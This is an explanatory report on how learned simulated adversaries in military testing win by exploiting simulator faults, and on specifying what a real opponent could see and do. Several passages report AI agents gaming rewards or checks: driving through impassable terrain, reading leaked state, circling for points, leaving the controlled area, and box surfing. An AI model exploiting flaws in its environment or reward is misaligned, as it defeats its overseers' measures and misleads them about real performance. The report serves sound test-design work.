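# Simulator exploitation by learned opponents: judging whether a simulated adversary's wins are real

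## Learned opponents, simulators and what a test result can show

A learned opponent is a simulated adversary whose tactics come from training, usually by trial and error, rather than from a script. Military testers use such opponents to see how autonomous systems, such as self-piloting aircraft or driverless vehicles, fare against an enemy that adapts. By convention, the opponent is called "red" and the system under test "blue". When red wins, it may have found a real weakness in blue or a mistake in the simulation, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

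Both sides of this contest are now under development. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that an AI agent has been flying a modified F-16 fighter in live tests. Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the US Air Force plans to use the same AI tools for both the red and blue forces in its wargames.

### Why testers simulate the enemy

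Testers rarely have the enemy's equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for test organisations, lists the absence of real threats and targets as its first example of when simulation is critical. Its other examples include scenarios too large or too dangerous to stage live, and forces that are not available on the day. The department's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives cost and time as further reasons to use simulation.

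Major decisions can depend on the result of a simulator test. In its report for fiscal year 2021, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said that the F-35 fighter's initial operational test was complete except for 64 trials in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, against recent threat systems that no open-air range could supply. DOT&E later recorded that testers finished in September 2023 and that the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

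### Scripted and learned opponents

Simulated enemies have traditionally followed scripts. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how developers gather knowledge from experts such as fighter pilots, turn it into a conceptual model, and program the model as rules. These rules often take the form of a behaviour tree, a branching chart of conditions and actions that the computer works through again at each time step of the simulation. Some of the experts' knowledge is lost as it is turned into a program, and the resulting enemy is so predictable that instructors in pilot training have to control much of its behaviour by hand.

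Scripted opponents are useful partly because they are predictable. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes an open environment for training air-combat agents. Its scripted opponents range from one that flies in a straight line to aggressive and standoff types, and the paper presents them partly as reproducible benchmarks. A script's author can also explain why the opponent turned left. A learned opponent is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts. Nobody wrote down its tactics, so testers have to work out from its behavior why it acts as it does.

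The more important difference here is that a script seldom leads red into the simulator's faults, because its author had no reason to send red there. During training, a learned red tries whatever the software permits and keeps the actions that increase its reward, so it can learn to exploit those faults.

### How an opponent learns

In an invented engagement, a driverless blue vehicle leads three supply trucks up a valley towards a bridge. Two red armoured vehicles with guided missiles start behind a ridge and must reach the bridge and stop the convoy. At each time step, the red agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing its situation, and picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it picks for each observation. The simulator then moves everything forward one step and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well for red. Learning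 a policy by trial and error from these rewards is called reinforcement learning.

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) lists the observations, actions and rewards of an artificial commander trained at the US Army Research Laboratory in OpSim, a military simulator. The agent observed 17 items, including damage, ammunition, sensor range and the enemy units it perceived. It had 12 actions, such as moving forward, halting, firing and calling for fire support. It received +1.0 for each enemy unit destroyed and +0.5 for each one damaged, −1.0 and −0.5 for the same harm to its own side, and −0.01 at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal. The agent commanded the blue side, but the scheme works equally well for red.

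Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected total of reward over an engagement,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. In the formal account that Gorton and colleagues give, the other essential ingredient is a transition function: the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In a simulated test the transition function *is* the simulator. The agent has no other source of knowledge about how terrain, radar or missiles behave, so an error in the software is, for the agent, simply a fact about the world.

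In the valley, suppose the road around the ridge takes red 60 steps at an average of 2 km from the bridge. These distances and times are invented, but the reward is OpSim's. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the distance penalty is 0.01 × 2 × 60 = 1.2. If a flaw lets red drive straight through the ridge in 20 steps at the same average distance, the penalty is 0.4. The shortcut therefore raises red's total reward by 0.8, nearly as much as destroying a truck. A few chance collisions with the ridge that fail to stop the vehicle are enough for training to start favouring that route.

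Training gives an agent many opportunities to find a tactic by chance. Goecks and colleagues collected 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, about 80 a minute. Against the same enemy, a rule-based commander designed by military experts lost about 4 units a battle on average, while the trained commander lost 0.4. The trained commander fought only with its most lethal units, tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and kept the vulnerable ones out of contact, a tactic any officer would understand. In early experiments, however, the team had also found an agent sending armour across impassable terrain.

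Red needs an opponent to train against, and one option is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. When the two sides differ, as hunter and target do, they take turns training, with one side's policy frozen while the other adapts to it. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and its well-known defect, which is that an agent overfits to its current opponent and loses the ability to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep including old opponents in training. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement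 Learning* (2019). Another approach, prioritised fictitious self-play, draws past opponents from a pool and favours the more challenging ones.

Opponents trained this way can also control physical machines. *AgilePE* (2026) reports that a pursuer and an evader trained through self-play flew real quadrotor drones without further training.

A tester whose blue system is a finished product can run only half of the cycle, in which red adapts while blue stays fixed. Overfitting to one opponent is a problem when the aim is a strong all-round player, but it is close to what this tester wants, which is to find the weaknesses of one particular blue system. Unfortunately, red also overfits to the particular simulator.

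### What a combat simulator contains

Combat models often reduce to four activities, "move, shoot, look, and communicate" (Tolk, 2019, *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation*). A test adds a fifth component, scoring. Each component has versions that take few resources and versions that take many.

Movement depends on terrain, which most simulators store as a grid of cells with properties such as height and cover. In one common scheme, a vehicle has a number of movement points per time step and uses some to cross each cell, with mud taking more and a minefield more still. Tolk warns against attributes that affect the display but not the simulation itself. For example, a ridge's height might appear in the graphics but have no effect on movement.

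The easiest way to model sensing is to give every unit the simulator's *true state*, the exact position, speed and condition of each object. Real forces work from *sensor tracks*, estimates built from imperfect and delayed data. Many sensor models fall between the two. Some detect everything within a fixed radius, others check for a clear line of sight, and detailed radar models account for transmitted power, antenna gain and the target's radar cross-section. Even a simple infrared sensor model needs the ground temperature, because a target is visible only if it differs from its background.

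Simulators usually model weapon effects as probabilities. The chance that a shot destroys its target is the chance of a hit times the chance that a hit kills, or P = P(hit) × P(kill | hit). The chance that at least one of n shots destroys the target is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. If P(hit) is 0.6 and P(kill | hit) is 0.5, both invented values, one shot kills with probability 0.3 and three shots with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The formula for n shots assumes that the shots are independent. A real crew that has misjudged the range may well miss three times for the same reason, so an agent that learns to fire quick salvos could be benefiting from the independence assumption.

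Communications models range from perfect connectivity, perhaps with a delay, to explicit simulation of networks and bandwidth. Scoring turns the outcome into two sets of numbers that should be kept separate, the reward that trains red and the measures testers use to judge blue. Red maximises only its reward, which may not match what the testers meant by a win.

Tolk defines models as purposeful simplifications, and whether these shortcuts do harm depends on the model's purpose. Before turning to OpSim, Goecks and colleagues rebuilt the same brigade attack in the commercial game *StarCraft II*. The game's siege tanks represented armour, most units could carry only one weapon, and the team estimated damage and health values partly to keep the fight challenging for both sides. This is a sensible way to study learning algorithms, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a real tank company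 would lose.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three terms for how an organisation decides that a simulator is good enough. *Verification* means determining that a simulation accurately represents its developer's concept and specifications. *Validation* means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. *Accreditation* is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. Tolk says verification is about whether we built the simulation correctly, and validation is about whether we built the correct simulation.

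Accreditation covers only a simulator's stated use. The F-35's test committee accredited the Joint Simulation Environment on 1 September, just before the final test event, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*. A learned opponent makes accreditation harder to rely on, because validators can compare a simulator with live data only in the situations they thought to check, and hundreds of thousands of training battles will reach many others.

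### One engagement, three kinds of win

Return to the valley, and suppose that after training red stops the convoy in 100 of 200 test runs. All these figures are invented.

In 60 of the wins, red drives through the ridge and reaches the bridge long before blue expects anyone there. In 25, it stays on the road, but its observation includes the convoy's true position, so it waits behind cover and fires the moment the lead vehicle appears. In the remaining 15, red uses a tactic that a real force could use. It parks behind farm buildings at a bend where blue's sensors have a poor view, watches the road with its own cameras, lets the lead vehicle pass and destroys the trucks.

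Excluding the first 85 wins leaves red with 15 wins in 200, which lowers blue's loss rate from 50% to 7.5%. But 7.5% is not blue's true loss rate either, because a red agent that could not cross the ridge would have spent its training on something else, quite possibly on better ambushes.

Sorting such wins takes three separate questions.

*Did the win depend on a simulator artifact?* An artifact is a feature of the simulation with no counterpart in the world it represents, and winning by using one is simulator exploitation. The passable ridge is an artifact, and so is the channel that gives red the convoy's true position. An artifact like this channel, which gives red data that a real adversary could not obtain, is called an information leak.

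*Could a real adversary do it*, with its own sensors, equipment, people and time? If so, it is an available strategy. The answer can differ from what the first question suggests. Red's 25 wins with leaked positions depended on an artifact, but a real enemy with a small scout drone might get a position every half minute, and that might be enough. In other cases nobody can say, because the answer depends on how well a foreign weapon performs, and there is little intelligence about it.

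A real adversary might not choose a tactic that wins in the simulator. In the ambush, for example, red might lose both vehicles every time. A reward function may rate that as a fair exchange for three trucks, where a human commander would refuse it. Testers can't predict the adversary's choice just by asking what they would do themselves. "Adversaries may think differently than we do," Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division, said in the remarks that Losey reported.

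### Two ways to be wrong

A tester can dismiss a real weakness as an artifact. After watching red drive through a ridge 60 times, the tester can easily assume that the farm-building ambush is an artifact too, particularly if it looks odd. The driverless vehicle then enters service with a blind spot at road bends, and the enemy may be the first to discover it.

The tester can also mistake an impossible threat for a real one. Engineers who see the convoy lose at the bridge 60 times might add armour and a second radar to meet an attack from that side. The vehicle becomes heavier, slower and more expensive, but no safer at the bend. This error is at least visible in the budget, though the money will appear well spent once the new design stops losing in the simulator.

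Expert judgement offers some protection against the first error. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), which summarises a doctoral thesis, reports that agents with a team-level reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. This gives a reason to take learned tactics seriously. Recognition is weaker protection against the second error, since a textbook manoeuvre may have succeeded only because red knew exactly where blue was. A tactic that no pilot has seen before may still be feasible.

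## How learned opponents win by exploiting a simulator

A simulator's faults can lie in its terrain and physics, the data it gives red, its scoring, its clock, the consequences it leaves out or its model of blue. Each kind of fault gives red a different way to win and leaves different evidence in the logs. Most documented cases come from games and research simulators, and in several the learning agent was not playing red. They still show how an opponent finds a fault, because training works the same way on either side.

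### Terrain and physics

A simulated vehicle stays out of a lake only if the software checks for water on every move. If the check is missing, or fails at certain speeds and angles, the vehicle can drive across the lake. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game level in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes an object solid. A scripted agent followed its navigation map around the wall, but a learned agent found that it could walk through and kept doing so because the shortcut raised its reward.

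The clearest military example, which takes up one sentence of a paper, comes from the Army Research Laboratory experiments of Goecks and colleagues, in which blue was the learning side. In their TigerClaw scenario, a brigade attack, blue has to cross a wadi (a dry riverbed), defeat the red force and take control of certain places. In the *StarCraft II* version, units could cross the wadi only at a few points. Blue earned 10 points for crossing it and 10 for each red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating across it or for losing a unit of its own. Red did not learn. It either followed a script or made an all-out attack under the control of one of the game's built-in bots.

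The team trained the blue agent on 8,000 battles, with 20 processes collecting experience in parallel, and tested it in another 100 battles. It scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, although the human played only 10 battles. In OpSim, 39 parallel processes produced the training battles, and the team again ran 100 tests. The trained commander lost far fewer units than the rule-based one and raised red's average losses from 5.4 to 8.4.

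Goecks and colleagues report in one sentence that, in early experiments, their agent sent armour across impassable terrain by exploiting a fault in the simulator. They do not name the simulator, but the agent had an incentive to cross the terrain in both *StarCraft II* and OpSim. In *StarCraft II*, crossing the wadi earned as many points as destroying an enemy unit, and in OpSim the agent lost points at every step for each kilometre from the goal. The team found that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are discovered only when someone carefully inspects the trained policy's behaviour. Scores and casualty counts are a poor way to detect them.

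A learned opponent keeps searching for faults in a simulator after one is repaired. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected machine behaviour, drawn from the researchers involved or their published accounts. One concerns the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues (2020). Hiders and seekers trained as two opposing teams in a simulated playground with ramps, walls and boxes that they could move and lock in place. The hiders had a head start.

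At first the playground had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, so the seekers never saw them and always lost. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. For a while the agents did what the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked the doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.

Next, the seekers found a fault in the physics. They moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed on top of the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders found a different fault, in the walls that had stopped them from running away. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

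Faults in terrain and physics are among the easiest to see if someone checks for them. A map of all red's tracks will show vehicles on terrain they shouldn't be able to enter, often along one narrow line shared by hundreds of runs. A replay will show objects leaving the map, passing through each other or moving with nothing pushing them.

### Information leaks

Developers build red's observation from the simulator's memory, which also holds the true state. A single line of code can pass red a value it shouldn't see, and the leak may be hard to notice when the observation is a long list of numbers.

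*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes a learned red force built for a project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In the air scenario, red aircraft and missile-armed blue defences fight over two bridges. Red doesn't automatically see the whole battle. Its sensors first detect an object's position, then recognise its type, and at best identify its side and whether it is a casualty. But each unit's observations of the others also include their remaining ammunition. If they cover blue's missile batteries, red can tell when a battery is nearly empty, which none of the three sensor levels would reveal. The team doesn't report red using this information, so it is a possible leak rather than a documented exploit.

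The same scenario shows how to give red extra information fairly. A satellite sends red a periodic picture of the whole area through a ground station, and blue has an aircraft with orders to destroy that station. This is fair because blue can cut off the information by destroying the station, whereas it can do nothing about a leak. Red learned to concentrate its fighters where they could shoot the aircraft down.

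*AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that exploited a leak. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. The agent could read the network's hidden states, which is like reading the game engine's memory. In some runs, it learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing fireballs or made the fireballs fizzle out as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game, and the researchers warned that a policy relying on them would fail there.

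Some developers of learned attackers now guard against leaks. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to plan attacks on simulated computer networks, while a second model turned each plan into a program. The developers forbade both models to read the simulator's internal data, such as the flags that mark certain machines as decoys. In one of the programs, the attacker instead gave up on any machine after three failed attacks, which a real intruder could also do. A model may ignore a ban in its instructions, so a tester would still want to check which data the finished program reads.

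When there is a leak, red often turns towards blue before any of its sensors could have detected anything. It may also avoid every decoy on the first attempt or skip searching altogether. In the valley, a vehicle that never scans the road but always aims its gun at the correct bend is probably getting the convoy's position from somewhere other than its cameras.

### Scoring, boundaries and endings

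Red can also win in ways that the physics allows but the testers never intended. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, another case that Dharna and colleagues retell, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. A learned agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

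Combat scores have similar gaps. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles, rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields. The agents learned to leave enemies with regenerating shields alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot at them again. In experiments without this extra reward, agents raised their score by running out of the area in which the training software controlled them, after which the game's own competent AI took over and fought the battle. The designers had assumed from the rising score that the agents were learning to fight. They changed the boundary rules to prevent this exploit.

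A tester can look for such gaps on paper, for example in the reward that Chance and colleagues used in a coastal-defence scenario. Red received 5 points for each attack on an enemy unit. For a successful defence it received 100 points plus 10,800 minus the number of steps taken, a bonus meant to encourage quick wins. Red therefore lost 1 point for each step of delay but earned 5 for an additional attack during that step. If the discount factor is ignored, a red force that could prolong its attacks without losing would earn more than one that finished quickly. The team reports no such stalling, and limited ammunition may have prevented it.

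A program exploited the rules of a war game as early as 1981, when Douglas Lenat used EURISKO, which revised its own rules of thumb, to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game *Traveller*. As the story is usually told, human players brought balanced fleets, while EURISKO's consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships in large numbers, which the rules favoured. It won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The game worked as designed, but its rules were a poor guide to what makes a good fleet. This would be a serious problem for a navy, though it did not matter in a tournament.

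The usual sign of a scoring exploit is that red's reward stops tracking the military outcome. Reward keeps rising while the number of objectives taken stays flat, or battles last until the time limit for no tactical reason. Units may also gather at the edge of the map.

### Time steps, reaction speed and control precision

A simulator advances in steps and may not register what happens between them. In an invented example, a missile approaches a red aircraft at 900 m/s, the simulator updates every 0.1 s, and the missile explodes if it is within 10 m of the aircraft at an update. The missile travels 90 m between updates, but even on a perfect course it is within 10 m of the aircraft for only 20 m of its path. It therefore has a 20/90, or about 22%, chance of exploding. Careful developers check the whole path between updates. Without that check, training may favour small changes in the aircraft's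 speed that make the missile pass without exploding even more often.

Scoring can have the same problem when it samples behaviour too briefly. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best designs, to produce an electronic oscillator. The scoring function examined the output for 2 ms at a time. One circuit earned a near-perfect score without oscillating stably. It acted as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to stay steady for 2 ms. The circuit was physical hardware, but a simulated test that scores red over a short window has the same weakness.

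Agents in a simulator can also react faster and more precisely than real people or machines. Many policies choose a new action at every step, and the simulator carries it out exactly, without the delay of a radio link or a tired operator. Observers were impressed partly by the precise flying of the AI that beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight Trials. Coordination is easier too. In the air scenario of Chance and colleagues, red waited at the maximum range of blue's air defences until all the aircraft assigned to suppress them could attack at once. The tactic is sensible, but the simulator advanced in 10 s steps, so aircraft that acted within the same step effectively acted together. A tester would want to know whether the attack still works when one aircraft arrives half a minute late.

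A timing fault can even change the score without affecting the simulated fight. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a widely used cyber-defence simulator in which blue agents protect a company network against a scripted red attacker. Actions take time to complete, such as five steps to restore a machine from a clean copy. If blue orders a new action before the last one has finished, the simulator silently discards the new order, but still deducts a point from blue's score if that order was a restore.

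Two well-known learned defenders avoid the problem by checking whether an agent is busy. When the auditors switched off this check in one of them, H-MARL Expert, its agents carried out exactly the same actions at every step and nothing changed on the network, but its score fell by 146 points per episode. It normally lost about 136 points, so its losses roughly doubled.

Rice and colleagues report no red agent that exploits this fault. The scripted attacker does not learn and waits for its own actions to finish. But a learned red agent whose reward was blue's loss could increase that reward by provoking useless restore orders from a defender without the check. The fault can also work against red, because a learned attacker that issued an order at every step would lose any it gave while busy and might look weaker than it is. A simulator artifact can therefore hide a real weakness in blue as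 well as create a false one.

Testers can often see evidence of a timing exploit only by examining individual steps. For example, a missile's track may pass through a target without a detonation, or red's controls may flip from one extreme to the other at every update. To find a fault like the one in the cyber simulator, testers have to compare the orders each agent gave with the actions the simulator carried out.

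### Missing costs

A trained red force will make free use of whatever the simulator doesn't limit. Chance and colleagues ran their air scenario in a simulator that leaves out morale, fatigue, maintenance and consumables such as fuel. In 200 evaluation battles, the trained red force won 91%, while a human-written plan won 27%. The omissions can't explain this gap by themselves, because they applied to the human's plan too. But only the trained force had 40 million steps to learn to exploit them, and the published figures don't show how much of its lead depends on that.

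The developers warn that a real commander might not accept the risks their agent takes. Goecks and colleagues had the same concern about policies that sacrifice units for a higher final reward. They penalised losses but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. Under OpSim's reward, blue gained a net 1 point by giving up one unit to destroy two, even if the unit it gave up was its last in the area.

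If the simulation omits a real constraint, such as a fuel limit, red can use a tactic that no real force could carry out. Adding the constraint to the simulation fixes this. If the reward undervalues losses, red's tactic may be feasible but one that few commanders would choose. Correcting this requires a judgement about the adversary, since some real forces accept very heavy losses.

Testers can often work out what a win would have used up, even though the simulator never recorded it. If the logs contain every aircraft's position and speed, an engineer can calculate how much fuel each would have burned and count the wins in which an aircraft needed more than a full tank. To check red's losses, testers only need to list what it had left after each win.

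### Weak models of blue

Red may win only because the blue force in the simulator is easier to beat than the real one. For their master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) trained a blue force of two units against a red unit that followed simple rules. They then froze blue's policy and trained red against it. Their first blue agent acted at random as soon as red did anything unfamiliar. They trained another blue agent against a red unit that moved randomly, and used it as the opponent for three learned red agents.

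One of these red agents went to meet blue in a town and usually won, although blue had cover and two units to red's one. Blue typically did not shoot back. The other two red agents never attacked. Red's wins are therefore weak evidence of good tactics, because blue had not learned to respond to an approaching enemy.

How much such a win matters depends on what controls the blue side. If the simulator runs the actual software of the system under test, a failure to shoot back is a serious defect that the test is meant to find. Learned players have beaten strong Go programs and simulated humanoids by exploiting this kind of error in their opponents. If the simulator instead runs a simplified stand-in, the real system may not have the defect.

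Even the real software will perform badly if the simulator gives it bad sensor data. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of the cyber-defence simulator that Rice and colleagues audited. They found that blue's observations sometimes failed to show that red had broken into a machine, so blue detected far fewer attacks on certain machines. Blue was also supposed to lose points for each machine that red took over, but only some types of attack reliably triggered the deduction. A learned red would benefit from concentrating on the machines where blue detected fewer attacks. The attackers supplied with that version were scripted, and Emerson and colleagues do not report any learned attacker doing this.

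The results of Masukawa and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell a weak defender from a weak simulator. Their learned attacker increased the losses of four cyber defenders by an average of 628% compared with the simulator's standard scripted attacker. The average score of one defender, H-MARL Expert, fell from −133 to −850. The team attributes the increase to the defenders, which had trained only against scripted attackers with fixed behavior.

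The audit by Rice and colleagues offers some support for that view. They wrote an attacker by hand that takes control of machines faster than the standard one and keeps returning to those it already controls. It drove H-MARL Expert to −843, almost the same score as the learned attacker did. This suggests that more aggressive priorities are enough to defeat this defender, without any obscure trick. The result isn't conclusive, because both attackers ran in the same simulator and could have benefited from the same faults. A graph-based defender also did better against the hand-written attacker, scoring −1,116, than a retrained version of it did against the learned one, scoring −2,084. More aggressive priorities may therefore explain only part of the learned attacker's success against the graph-based defender.

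When the model of blue is at fault, the evidence is in blue's logs. For example, blue has a target in range and doesn't fire, or an intruder takes over a machine without triggering an alarm. Red's wins may also cluster on a few machines or approach routes that have nothing in common except poor detection.

### A thin public record

No testers appear to have published a case in 2025 or 2026 in which a learned red agent beat a military system under test by exploiting a simulator fault. Among the closest cases, *Trident* reports large wins by a learned attacker but does not trace them to faults in the simulator. The CAGE 4 audit documents faults in detail, but no learned attacker that exploited them. The case of armour crossing impassable terrain was a real exploit in military research, but it dates from 2021, the learning side was blue, and the published description is a single sentence.

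One reason may be that combat simulations have produced few strong learned opponents. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass human or hard-coded agents in combat simulations for wargaming and often performed poorly as scenarios grew. Goecks et al. and Chance et al. each succeeded in single, fairly small scenarios.

Exploits also go unrecorded. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of their 26 anecdotes had not been documented before. Sometimes nobody could have found the fault from the logs. The standard CAGE 4 evaluation record shows a discarded order as "Sleep" and omits both the reward at each step and the true state of the network. Rice and colleagues believe this is why the effect of the discarded orders went unreported for so long. Military testers have another reason not to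 report exploits, because describing how red won may reveal blue's weaknesses.

For these reasons, a count of published cases says very little about how often learned opponents exploit simulators. The expected number of published cases is roughly

N × p × d × r,

where N is the number of policies that developers have trained, p is the share that exploit a fault, d is the share of those exploits that somebody detects, and r is the share of detected exploits that somebody publishes. Take 1,000 policies, with invented values for the rest. If 30% exploit a fault, developers detect 20% of these and publish 5% of what they detect, the result is three published cases. If only 3% exploit a fault, but developers detect 80% and publish 12.5%, the result is again three. The underlying rates differ by a factor of ten.

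Published cases also overrepresent faults that are easy to notice and fun to describe, such as a boat that circles in flames. A red force that has access to blue's remaining missile count is easier to miss, because its behaviour looks like good judgement. To estimate how often policies depend on a fault, we would need developers to report how many policies they trained, how many they inspected and how many of those inspected depended on one. None of the works described here gives all three numbers.

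## Setting out what the real opponent can see, do and know

Testers' first task is to write down, before training starts, what the real opponent could see, do and know, so that they can later judge whether red won fairly. If they wait until red has won, they will be arguing about a result that some of them like and others don't, and someone can usually justify a small change to the limits, such as a slightly longer radar range.

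US test programmes already write similar documents for conventional tests. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* guidance requires a test plan to explain how a threat assessment will shape the test environment and how the system's performance against those threats will be shown. DoD's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes the Army's Threat Test Support Package, which sets out the threat to portray in a particular test.

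People fill the gaps in these documents with common sense. A range crew knows without being told that an empty launcher has to be reloaded. A learned opponent lacks that common sense, so its specification has to spell such things out. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), offers little help here because it excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature.

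### What goes into the specification

The table below specifies the two red vehicles in the valley, which now also have a surveillance radar on a hill. All values and sources in the table are invented. High confidence means someone has measured the value on the real equipment, medium means it comes from documents or reports, and low means an analyst has estimated it.

| Entry | What red has | Source | Confidence | Can the enemy change it? |
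|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Detects a truck up to 8 km away with a clear view; scans every 10 s; error of 20 m in range and 0.5° in bearing | Tests of a captured radar | High | Only with new equipment |
| Cameras | Identify a truck up to 2 km away by day; 40° field of view | Manufacturer's brochure | Medium | Only with new equipment |
| False tracks and jamming | Two false tracks an hour; jamming halves the radar's range | Comparison with a similar radar | Low | Partly, with better software |
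| Communications | Radar reports reach the vehicles 2 s late; no radio contact through the ridge | Intercepted signals | Medium | Partly, with a relay |
| Movement | 60 km/h on roads, 20 km/h off them; no slopes above 30° | Vehicle trials | High | Only with new equipment |
| Weapons and stocks | Four missiles per vehicle, 4 km range, no reloads | Captured missiles; supply reports | High for range, medium for stocks | Stocks, within weeks |
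| Decision time | At least 15 s from a new track to a shot | Reports on exercises | Medium | Yes, by training or automation |
| Prior knowledge of blue | The road and the usual departure times, but not blue's software | Analyst's judgement | Low | Yes, if it captures a vehicle |
| Acceptable losses | One vehicle of the two | Analyst's judgement | Low | Yes |
| Rules of engagement | Crews identify a target by camera before firing | Reports on past operations | Medium | Yes, by order |

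Some entries describe things the simulator can't yet represent. *BVR Sim*, for example, has incomplete models of electronic warfare, communications and terrain masking. These entries still belong in the specification as known gaps. The Department of Defense's manual on simulation for operational tests requires validation plans to describe any missing parameter that may significantly influence the results.

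Weapon entries need units that don't depend on the simulator. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft inside an enemy's cannon zone has an 80% chance of destruction at each simulation step. After three steps its chance of survival is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If someone halved the step length without adjusting that figure, the cannon would become far deadlier per second. The specification should give the rate of fire, the chance of a hit per shot and the number of rounds, which the programmers can convert into per-step values.

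Decision time is easy to confuse with how often the agent acts. In the scenarios supplied with *BVR Sim*, agents choose a new command every 0.4 s. The agents in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* held each command for about 5 s, so that they would commit to a manoeuvre instead of oscillating. Holding commands this long delays an agent's responses by less than the 5 s interval suggests. If something happens at a random moment, the next decision comes about 2.5 s later on average, and the agent bases it on current data. To represent a crew that needs 15 s to decide, the simulator has to delay the agent's response by 15 s.

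Prior knowledge is the hardest entry to enforce because much of it is stored in the policy's weights and never appears in the observation. A red agent trained against blue's actual software may have fought it millions of times. A real enemy could do something similar only with a captured vehicle or a good copy of its software. The specification should therefore state which version of blue the red agent may train against, and why a real adversary might have access to it.

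### From true state to sensor track

A simulator that models sensing properly turns the true state into a sensor track in several steps:

1. The sensor model checks whether the target is within range and inside the field of view, with nothing in the way.
2. It draws a random number to decide whether the sensor detects the target on this scan. The chance depends on distance, the target's size and shape, weather and jamming.
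3. It adds error to the measured range and bearing. It also creates some false detections, such as those that birds, rocks or decoys would cause.
4. A tracking program matches the new measurements to existing tracks and estimates each object's position, speed and uncertainty. It may merge two trucks into one track, or swap two that pass close together.
5. The program assigns the track a type, such as "truck", which may be wrong.
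6. A communications model delivers the track to the unit that needs it, late or not at all.
7. The software scales the numbers and places them in red's observation.

The code should read the true state only in the first three steps and when it calculates whether a radio message gets through. The rest of the code should use measurements.

*BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an open environment for long-range air combat, shows how to reason about one such observation. Its agent flies an F-16 and tries to evade a missile. At long range a missile is too small for the aircraft's radar to track, but the aircraft can track the enemy fighter and detect the flash of a launch. The agent therefore receives the missile's launch position and the time since launch, but not its current position.

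By contrast, the agent in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) receives the distance, direction and closing speed of the nearest incoming missile. That might be fair for an aircraft with a sensor that can track missiles, but a specification has to name the sensor. Even *BVR Gym* has a second scenario that, as a deliberate simplification, gives the agent the enemy aircraft's location "without any interference". A tester who reused that scenario for a learned red force would have to add a radar model between the enemy's true location and what the agent receives.

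Real operators also have some idea of how far to trust a track, so red's observation can fairly include the track's uncertainty. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) includes it for a drone that chases its target with a single camera, which has a limited field of view and noisy pixels, and can lose sight of the target behind other objects.

### A worked example with one radar

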